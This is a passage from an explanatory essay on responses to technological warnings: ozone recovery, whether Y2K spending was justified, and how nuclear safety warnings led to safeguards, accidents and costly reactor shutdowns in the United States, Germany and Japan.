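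Ungar's argument explains attention better than policy. Americans boycotted sprays ten years before anyone had seen a hole, although they had already heard that the ozone layer was a protective shield. That idea was still familiar in the early 1980s, when interest collapsed. In the experiment on environmental metaphors, a metaphor made readers feel that they understood more but did not improve their test scores. Many people confused ozone depletion with global warming and came to believe that the ozone hole caused the warming.

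The comparison with climate change cannot show which explanation matters most because the two problems differ in nearly every relevant way. A small number of companies produced CFCs, and the largest stood to gain from substitutes. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many customers. Fossil fuels power most of the economy, and the losses from replacing them would fall heavily on their producers. A better metaphor for climate change would not have changed these economic differences. The metaphor of a hole in a shield probably made it easier for politicians to act quickly on CFCs once action was affordable.

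### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-destroying substances covered by the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

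The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the hole with NASA, attributes the difference to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept a larger area cold enough for the destructive clouds to form. The hole would have been even larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

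Factories are still allowed to use certain ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, and more of these chemicals escape than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed more monitoring stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but could not agree on either.

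Of the substitutes for CFCs, HCFCs do much less damage to the ozone layer and HFCs barely affect it, but both are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are too, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975, so replacing them has still reduced warming overall. But as demand for cooling grew, HFCs threatened to cancel part of that benefit.

Governments used the same treaty to correct this. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, they agreed to reduce HFCs gradually because of climate change, not ozone depletion. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, is among the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty covers, and atmospheric measurements still do not match the emissions countries report.

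## Was the spending on the year 2000 computer problem justified?

Unlike the chemists who warned about CFCs, the programmers who warned about the year 2000 problem, often called Y2K, knew exactly when serious damage could occur. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. Repairing the most important systems was probably worth the money, but searching every car, refrigerator and sprinkler for a hidden clock was much harder to justify. Nobody collected the data that would show how much of the total was wasted.

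### How two digits cause an error

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, and a punched card held only 80 characters. Programmers saved space by writing 1965 as 65. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) considers this a sensible decision for the time. Few programmers expected their code to still be in use in 2000, but much of it was.

A program that stores years as two digits calculates a person's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. For someone born in 1955, it correctly gets 99 − 55 = 44 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 55 = −55. Some programs would stop running when they got a negative age. Others would drop the minus sign and treat a 45-year-old as 55, which is worse in one respect because the answer looks plausible.

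The same thing happens with money. A borrower who takes out a $1,000 loan in 1999 at 5 percent simple interest owes $50 in interest after a year. A program that counts 99 years instead of one will charge $4,950. In January 2000, a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly keeping a film for 100 years.

Some errors came early. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but the computer knew only that she was born in "88". Programmers had three main remedies:

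- Expansion: they rewrote every year with four digits, in the programs and in all the stored data. This was the most reliable repair, but it was expensive, and connected systems had to change together.
- Windowing: they kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. For example, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999.
- Replacement: they bought a new system, which often came with new features and new delays.

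Windowing was cheaper than expansion, but it only postpones the problem. With the window above, the program correctly calculates that a person born in 1955 is 45 in 2000, but in 2020 it reads the year as 1920 and calculates the person's age as −35. Two companies that choose different windows can also misread each other's data. Thomas points out that nobody knows how many of these systems have yet to fail.

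### Decades of delay

People in computing knew about the fault long before 2000. A US government standard of 1968 specified two-digit years, and its 1988 replacement recommended four. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) describes the story as folklore among computer people in the 1980s. Most organisations did nothing because changing all their data seemed far too expensive for such a distant threat.

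In September 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*, which drew much wider attention to the problem. Managers still responded slowly. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 percent of senior managers were. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

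The US Air Force was no quicker. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) is a detailed study of its preparations, based on interviews with the staff who did the work. According to its *Background* chapter, three people were handling the issue at Air Force level in 1995. One of them recalled feeling like a vacuum cleaner salesman when trying to interest the leadership in it.

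### How alarm became work

Pressure from auditors, regulators and legislators made senior managers responsible for acting on the warning. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that auditors might not approve their accounts unless they showed that critical systems would keep working. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded listed companies that anti-fraud rules covered what they disclosed about Y2K. The commission also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

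From September 1997, Representative Stephen Horn issued report cards on federal agencies' year 2000 work, and the Department of Defense got a C− on the first. An Air Force official said Horn "probably did more to spur this whole process on than anybody". In February 1998, President Bill Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work across government and industry.

Fear of lawsuits had made many suppliers unwilling to say whether their products would work. In October 1998 Congress therefore protected organisations from liability for inaccurate statements about Y2K made in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, let companies defend themselves in court by showing they had made a reasonable effort to prevent failures. This gave them another reason to do the work and keep records of it.

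The first task was to find out what needed fixing. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas asked 60 computer directors at a large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, none was confident. Many firms had lost track of the current version of their own software.

Testing could be as simple as moving a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. A Swedish utility did the same with a nuclear reactor's computers, which did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

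### Urgency for firms, calm for households

Officials wanted companies to worry enough to act without frightening the public. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, counted public overreaction among the main dangers. People might hoard medicines or all withdraw their savings at once. According to *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* in The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

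American officials therefore gave different audiences different messages. Koskinen's council held two "action weeks", in October 1998 and spring 1999, to urge small businesses to prepare. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, meanwhile emphasized how well prepared large companies and markets were. The Senate committee credits him with discouraging companies from stockpiling and investors from selling. By the last months of 1999, the national coordinators were working mainly to maintain public confidence.

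Other bodies undercut officials' reassurance. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Some households stored water and tinned food, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, but there was no general panic. The reassurance was easier to believe because officials could point to repairs that companies had finished, which they could not have done in 1997.

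### A bill nobody can add up

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, total | $300–500 billion | Thomas |
| World, private sector | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| United States, total | $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government | Senate committee |
| Australia, total | A$12 billion | Quiggin, citing the government |

These figures are very rough. Thomas says the world total is "not well evidenced". Quiggin suspects the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most and expected to spend only A$544 million. Much of the money also went on equipment organisations would have replaced anyway. One Air Force unit used Y2K funds to replace generators dating to 1948. Some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.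 However, the Air Force's cost figures left out much of the staff time that Y2K took from other projects.

The price of repairs also fell quickly. In 1996 experts put it at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. At 3 cents a line, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost $15,000, compared with at least $500,000 at the 1996 price. An organisation that started late could therefore spend far less and be just as well protected, but only because earlier customers had paid to develop the tools.

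### The case for waiting

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had criticised the spending before 2000, thinks most of it was wasted. He argues that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and left the rest until something broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Computers had always been unreliable, and people had ways of coping.

Suppose a firm has 100 systems, five of which will fail, and checking and repairing them all in advance costs $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If each failure costs $5,000 in repairs and lost work, the firm would lose only $25,000 by waiting. But if the systems are critical and each failure costs $1 million, waiting would cost $5 million. The right policy therefore depends on the system, and a single policy for all of them is bound to waste money or take needless risks.

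Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the issue, as did many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States. None of them suffered serious disruption. The American council replied that small firms had probably fixed their problems without telling anyone, since over 70 percent of companies in earlier surveys had already had Y2K faults that the public never noticed. Quiggin reasonably answers that repairing faults as they appear is the approach known as "fix on failure".

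Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and the consultants Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is less convincing, because repairs may partly explain the quiet year, and Gartner's 35 percent was a guess. Moreover, in December 1999 faulty card machines in Britain rejected valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

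Few large organisations chose fix on failure, even if it was sensible, and Quiggin attributes this to managers' fear of blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings but could lose their job or a lawsuit if something failed. Repairing everything was safe whether or not the repairs were needed, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Lawsuits are more common in English-speaking countries, which may help explain why those countries worried most. Maor's account of deliberate overreaction suggests that politicians face similar incentives.

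### Did the unprepared countries really do nothing?

Italy did less than the United States, but it still spent an estimated $2.5 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adjusted spending for the size of each country's digital systems, using telephone lines as a stand-in. Italy spent $97 per line and the United States $195, a much smaller gap than the stories about Italian indifference suggest. Bulgaria, which spent $2 per line, is better evidence for the sceptics. But telephone lines are a crude measure and may not show how much a country depended on old software.

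Late starters also benefited from fixes made for others. Once a manufacturer had corrected a product for its American customers, its Italian customers could use the corrected version. Late starters could also skip much of the testing, because earlier work had shown which kinds of equipment were likely to fail. Quiggin objects that they couldn't have relied on earlier results if every device really needed checking, and that if they could, Australia should have done the same.

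The first objection is a good argument against the claim that every device needed checking, but it does not apply to shared software or tools. The second holds for a single country, but not every country could have waited, since somebody had to test the equipment first. The countries that depended most on computers also had the most to lose by waiting.

Low failure counts may also be misleading. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were embarrassed. Many organisations had also set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year, which avoided the failure but left the fault in place.

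### The failures nobody notices

Thomas argues the opposite from experience. He ran Y2K services for the consulting firm Deloitte, so he had a professional stake in the work, but he also saw the faults it uncovered. BP's exploration business told his consultants that a single error they found on its oil platforms had justified its whole programme. The British military discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These examples show that some repairs were valuable, but they don't show that the average repair was.

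The strongest argument against waiting comes from a failure in Sheffield, England. The chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so screening programs use her date of birth to calculate the risk. In January 2000, after ten years of working perfectly, a laboratory system used in nine hospitals began to miscalculate it. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

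Fix on failure works when people can see the failure and repair it before it does much damage. It suits a jammed ticket machine, but not a screening program that gives believable wrong answers, because people don't notice the errors in time and the damage can be irreversible.

Repairs carried risks too. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the turn of the year. For several days afterwards it received only a trickle of data from five satellites.

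### The search for faulty chips

Much of the public alarm was about chips with hidden clocks inside machinery. These chips had to be replaced because programmers could not rewrite them. The New York Review of Books put the worldwide number at around 50 billion. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, which would have meant at least a billion faulty chips. The Senate committee reports that by the end of 1999, testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, or about 500,000 chips.

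Some earlier tests had given similar results. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About 4 percent of those, or roughly three, had a problem. Even three faulty controllers can matter in a food factory, where an undercooked batch may be dangerous.

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous. It was right to judge the spending by the evidence available at the time, since the lower failure rate became known too late to save most of the money. That evidence justified a serious effort, but not every part of it. Organisations knew well before 1999 that a wrong date on a printout mattered less than a wrong date in a fuel calculation, and they could have spent less on fixing printouts.

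### What the Air Force kept and threw away

The Air Force tried to set priorities by sorting its systems into four classes, from most to least critical, but this failed. Units decided that many of their systems were not critical when headquarters imposed extra requirements on critical ones, then reversed that decision when Congress offered money for critical systems. The chapter *Managing ICT Complexity* reports that all systems received much the same scrutiny, apart from a small group of the most critical.

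Senior officers made this worse by refusing to accept any risk. After adding a single line break to a program of about 500,000 lines, one team had to repeat the Y2K tests, have them independently checked and get approval from a lieutenant general. Auditors told one base, "If it's got power, check it." Another base spent months on an inventory that included finding out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser would be affected. The chapter *Managing ICT Risk* estimates that the Air Force changed up to half of its computing items but only 2 to 5 percent of other equipment, so most of the extra checking found nothing to fix.

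Several improvements outlasted the deadline. The Air Force had built up a laboratory that tested software on a realistic network, and more senior commanders understood how much their missions depended on computers. The Air Force also learned from a freeze on software changes that many of its usual updates may not have been urgent. One group that had been issuing more than one new version a week issued fewer than one every three months during the freeze. Managers feared a surge of delayed changes in March 2000, but it never came.

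Other gains disappeared within months. The Air Force had compiled its first comprehensive inventories of its systems and of how they worked together on particular missions. After the new year, nobody had the money or the duty to keep the inventories current. At a workshop in April 2000, an official trying to find someone to take over one of the databases asked colleagues, "Do you guys want it?" The temporary Y2K office also closed, and staff complained that everyone was returning to business as usual.

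The National Research Council's study relies heavily on interviews at two bases and several headquarters, so it is better evidence of how people experienced the work than of what the work achieved. The Council judged the response effective based on the outcome but did not try to calculate whether it was worth the cost, and some of the managers interviewed were sure it was not.

### What evidence could settle the dispute?

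The quiet New Year, like the safety record after Asilomar, is consistent with either successful precautions or a small danger. To find out how much the precautions helped, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that had done different amounts of work. Two hospitals with the same old software would be a much better comparison than Italy and the United States. They would also have to count failures the same way at both hospitals, including those that staff fixed quietly and wrong answers that nobody noticed at first.

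Test records would help even more. For each fault engineers found, an evaluator could ask what would have happened if they had not fixed it, how soon someone would have noticed and what a later repair would have cost. The spending was excessive if most faults would only have caused a misprinted date, but well worth it if many would have stopped a factory or corrupted medical results for months. The evaluator would also need to separate spending on Y2K repairs from spending on upgrades that were due anyway.

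An experiment before the deadline would have provided the cheapest evidence. A large organisation could have picked a few hundred minor systems at random, moved the clocks forward on unrepaired copies, recorded what broke, and used the results to decide whether to check the remaining thousands. Many organisations ran similar tests, but mainly to find faults in particular systems. Suppliers had little reason to publish results that might reduce their sales.

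Hardly anyone tried to evaluate the work afterwards. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and had no cost-benefit analysis. The final report of Koskinen's council was about 30 pages long. About 25 years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that there was still almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem or the value of the alternatives, and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

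## Did warnings make nuclear power safer, or stop it being built?

Warnings about nuclear power led to both safeguards and backlash. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators ran their reactors more safely and got far more electricity out of them. By then utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors, mostly because demand had slowed and construction costs were climbing. The clearest harm from fear came after 2011, when Germany and Japan shut reactors they had already built. Companies and regulators ignored some of the best-founded warnings, which came from engineers and scientists who knew the plants or their sites well.

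### A worst case without odds

In the 1950s, American companies did not want to build large reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, therefore commissioned a study of how bad an accident could be. According to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the 1957 study estimated that an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

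The study called such an accident extremely unlikely but had no good way to calculate the odds. The experts it consulted guessed anywhere from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. With a loss of $7 billion, the expected property damage per reactor would range from $70,000 a year down to $7. A safeguard costing $10,000 a year could therefore cost much less than the expected damage it prevented, or much more.

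Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It capped liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst-case damage, with the government covering most of that amount. The cap got the industry started, but it also let critics ask why a supposedly safe technology needed one.

The death toll was easier to remember than the qualifications around it. Time magazine later judged that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, but the commission did not release it until 1973.

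### The summary that oversold the study

In 1972 the commission began a much larger study to supply the missing probabilities, partly to help Congress decide whether to renew the liability cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating reactors in 1975 and published the results that October as the Reactor Safety Study.

Its analysts started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and calculated the chance that each safety system would then fail. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and two backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. But if one time in 1,000 a flood or a maintenance error disables both pumps together, the risk is about 11 times as high. These "common cause" failures are hard to estimate because engineers must first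 think of the ways they could happen.

The NRC's press release on the study expressed little doubt, saying that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. After a congressman complained, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that the study greatly understated its margins of error, that its authors had evaded some valid criticism, and that the executive summary described the contents poorly. Lewis said the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

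On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The statement, sent to Congress by the NRC's chairman (Hendrie, 1979), also supported wider use of the study's methods, which Lewis's group had praised. The public mostly heard about the retraction. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast on television days later, said the retraction had given opponents a "psychological boost".

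The retraction came ten weeks before Three Mile Island. The body of the study warned that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks regulators worried about and could be just as serious, but the dispute over the summary obscured this useful warning. The study's figures implied that the United States should already have expected an accident like the one at Three Mile Island.

### The memo before Three Mile Island

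In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Pressure in the reactor fell, but the gauge that operators relied on showed the water level rising, so they wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. No harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, wrote a memo explaining the mistake. He warned that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would lose its water and be damaged. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, raised similar concerns. Thirteen months after the memo, operators still had no new instructions.

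On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the core melted. *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, which it never did. A page of instructions would probably have prevented the accident, so almost any estimate of the risk would have justified sending one.

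The panel, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that the building had contained most of the radiation. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles, which means about a 50 percent chance of no extra deaths. About 325,000 of those people would eventually die of cancer anyway. The main health effect was severe but short-lived distress.

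Years of reassurance made both the Three Mile Island accident and the distress it caused worse. The Kemeny Commission wrote that after a long period without public injuries, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Officials gave emergency planning a low priority, in part because they didn't want to alarm people, and no community within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. During the accident, some NRC officials recommended an evacuation after misinterpreting a burst of radiation, and others wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble would explode. The governor advised pregnant women and young children living nearby to leave.

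Residents therefore heard confused warnings from the institutions that had told them not to worry, which helps explain the accident's high signal value.

### Why companies let their rivals inspect them

The Kemeny Commission thought existing rules were already so complex that companies confused following them with being safe, and it wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

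About 30 years later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. Many of them worked at other nuclear plants, so they knew what to look for and took good ideas back to their own plants. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and ended in a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

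INPO's president met privately once a year with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-rated plants lower premiums, and would probably have stopped covering a company that left INPO.

Executives accepted this treatment because a bad accident at one plant could close every plant, a dependence the sociologist Joseph Rees described in his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has also required every reactor owner to contribute if damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. The maximum contribution was originally $5 million per reactor and is now more than $150 million.

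Peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it. From 1984 INPO complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988 after an industry panel condemned their recovery plan. It also helped that the industry had few companies, fixed sites and similar reactors. Oil companies, which compete with one another and guard their drilling technology, would find it much harder to open their operations to rivals.

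| US industry median | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output a reactor was able to produce | 62.7% | 91.1% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns | 7.3 | 0 |

These figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which also reports that risk, as modeled by the NRC, fell by a factor of 3 to 7 at representative plants. The institute is the industry's lobby group, but the underlying data come from INPO and the NRC. Across 100 reactors of equal size, the increase in output would be equivalent to adding about 31 reactors, so much of the spending on reliability may have paid for itself.

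INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and in 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and mergers to a 10 percent rise in operating performance. Peer inspection also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the 1977 warning, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

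### Warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima

Soviet engineers also had a warning in 1983, when tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other plants that they would make changes but had not made them by 26 April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button during a badly run test and the reactor exploded. About 30 people died within months, and a 2005 assessment by United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed.

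Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had prepared it for tsunami waves of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel said that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres into the plant. Geologists had also found traces of an enormous tsunami from the year 869. TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and did not give the regulator the 2008 figure until 7 March 2011.

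Four days later, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site and knocked out nearly all the backup generators, the kind of common-cause failure that had made the 1975 risk estimates so uncertain. Three reactor cores melted. A sea wall would have been expensive and might not have been ready in time, but watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have cost much less. Down the coast, the Tokai plant had raised the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after a new local estimate. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres, and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor.

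Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's delay was unreasonable given what it knew. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but in 2025 a higher court reversed the decision, finding the forecast too unreliable to require them to shut down the plant. Doubts about the forecast are a stronger reason for not shutting down the plant than for not installing watertight doors.

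### Did fear end construction in the United States?

*Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an earlier version of the argument written with Hultman, puts much of the blame on slower growth in demand. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 3 percent, a rate at which doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then climbed to around 20 percent, which is ruinous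 for a project that needs billions of dollars years before it sells any power.

On this evidence, the accident was not to blame for most of the decline, but earlier warnings may have contributed. Safety rules were already tightening in the early 1970s, when scientists and campaigners were challenging reactors in hearings and in court, and those rules added to costs. New requirements after the accident also delayed plants already under construction. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) reproduces questions a utility would have faced if it had considered ordering a plant in 1983. One was whether another accident somewhere in the world might turn voters or regulators against the plant before it opened 12 to 14 years later. Fear could therefore deter investors even when the utility's engineers considered the plant safe.

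*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. It estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. It starts from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities had begun abandoning their plans years before the accident. The estimate is better read as the harm to health from burning fossil fuels than as the harm caused by the public's reaction to the accident.

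### What made reactors so expensive?

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied five decades of American data and found that later plants of a design cost more than the first, although engineers had expected repetition to make them cheaper. More than half the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the rise. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

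The effects of regulation and bad management are hard to separate in these figures. A new safety rule can force a builder to redesign pipes, tear out finished work and hire more supervisors, and all of this may show up as soft costs. But companies made themselves vulnerable to such changes. Koomey notes that many started construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.

Public fear does not explain much of the delay or extra cost of the two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. They had government support and a simplified design, but they opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate.

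### Why France kept building

France had few fossil fuels of its own, so the 1973 oil crisis pushed it towards nuclear power just as American utilities were retreating. In 1974 the government launched a programme that eventually supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. A single state-owned utility ordered batches of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer and borrowed cheaply with state backing. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers, in many custom designs.

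France had protests too, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. But opponents of nuclear power there had fewer ways to stop a plant, because the national government made the main decisions and the courts rarely intervened. The difference therefore cannot show that the French were less afraid, since their fear may simply have had less influence.

Even in France, costs rose. In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler calculated that the country's later reactors cost far more per unit of capacity than its first ones, although later studies using audited accounts found a smaller increase. After a long break in construction, the utility began building a reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007. It joined the grid 12 years late and cost about four times its original budget. Standard designs and steady orders seem to help control costs, but France lost its advantage once the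 orders stopped.

### The price of closing reactors

Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl and had shut all its plants by 1990. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version put the total at $12 billion a year and the additional deaths at about 1,100.

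Hand's rule gives a rough check on whether avoiding an accident was worth that much. Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, more than three times the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. The phase-out would then break even if the reactors it closed together had a 0.6 to 1.6 percent chance of such an accident each year. For ten reactors, that means one accident in roughly 600 to 1,700 reactor-years. Up to 2011, there had been two accidents with very large radioactive releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 7,000. On these numbers, the closures cost several times what they were worth, though an accident costing €5 trillion would reverse that conclusion.

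The estimate also depends on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on the value placed on each one. The European Union caps carbon emissions from power stations, so some of Germany's additional emissions may have led to cuts elsewhere. Germany had also agreed in 2000 to close its reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010 and withdrew the extension after Fukushima. If the earlier plan is the baseline, much less of the cost is due to the 2011 panic, although the total cost of the policy of closing reactors is the same.

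After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors for inspection and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less because of the higher prices, and that the cold caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they cite from the evacuation around the plant. Radiation from the accident has killed few people, if any.

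The weak point in this argument is that prices may not be why people used less electricity, since the government was also urging everyone to save power. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), attribute most of the reduction to those campaigns and find additional deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. The deaths follow from the loss of nuclear power under either explanation, but if the campaigns were the main cause, better advice to elderly people might have prevented many of them.

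Japan's initial shutdown of its reactors was easier to defend than leaving most of them idle for years. The country had just learned that its regulator had overlooked a fatal weakness at one plant, and nobody knew how many others shared it. As inspectors learned which reactors were sound, keeping those closed became harder to justify.

### Looser rules in 2026

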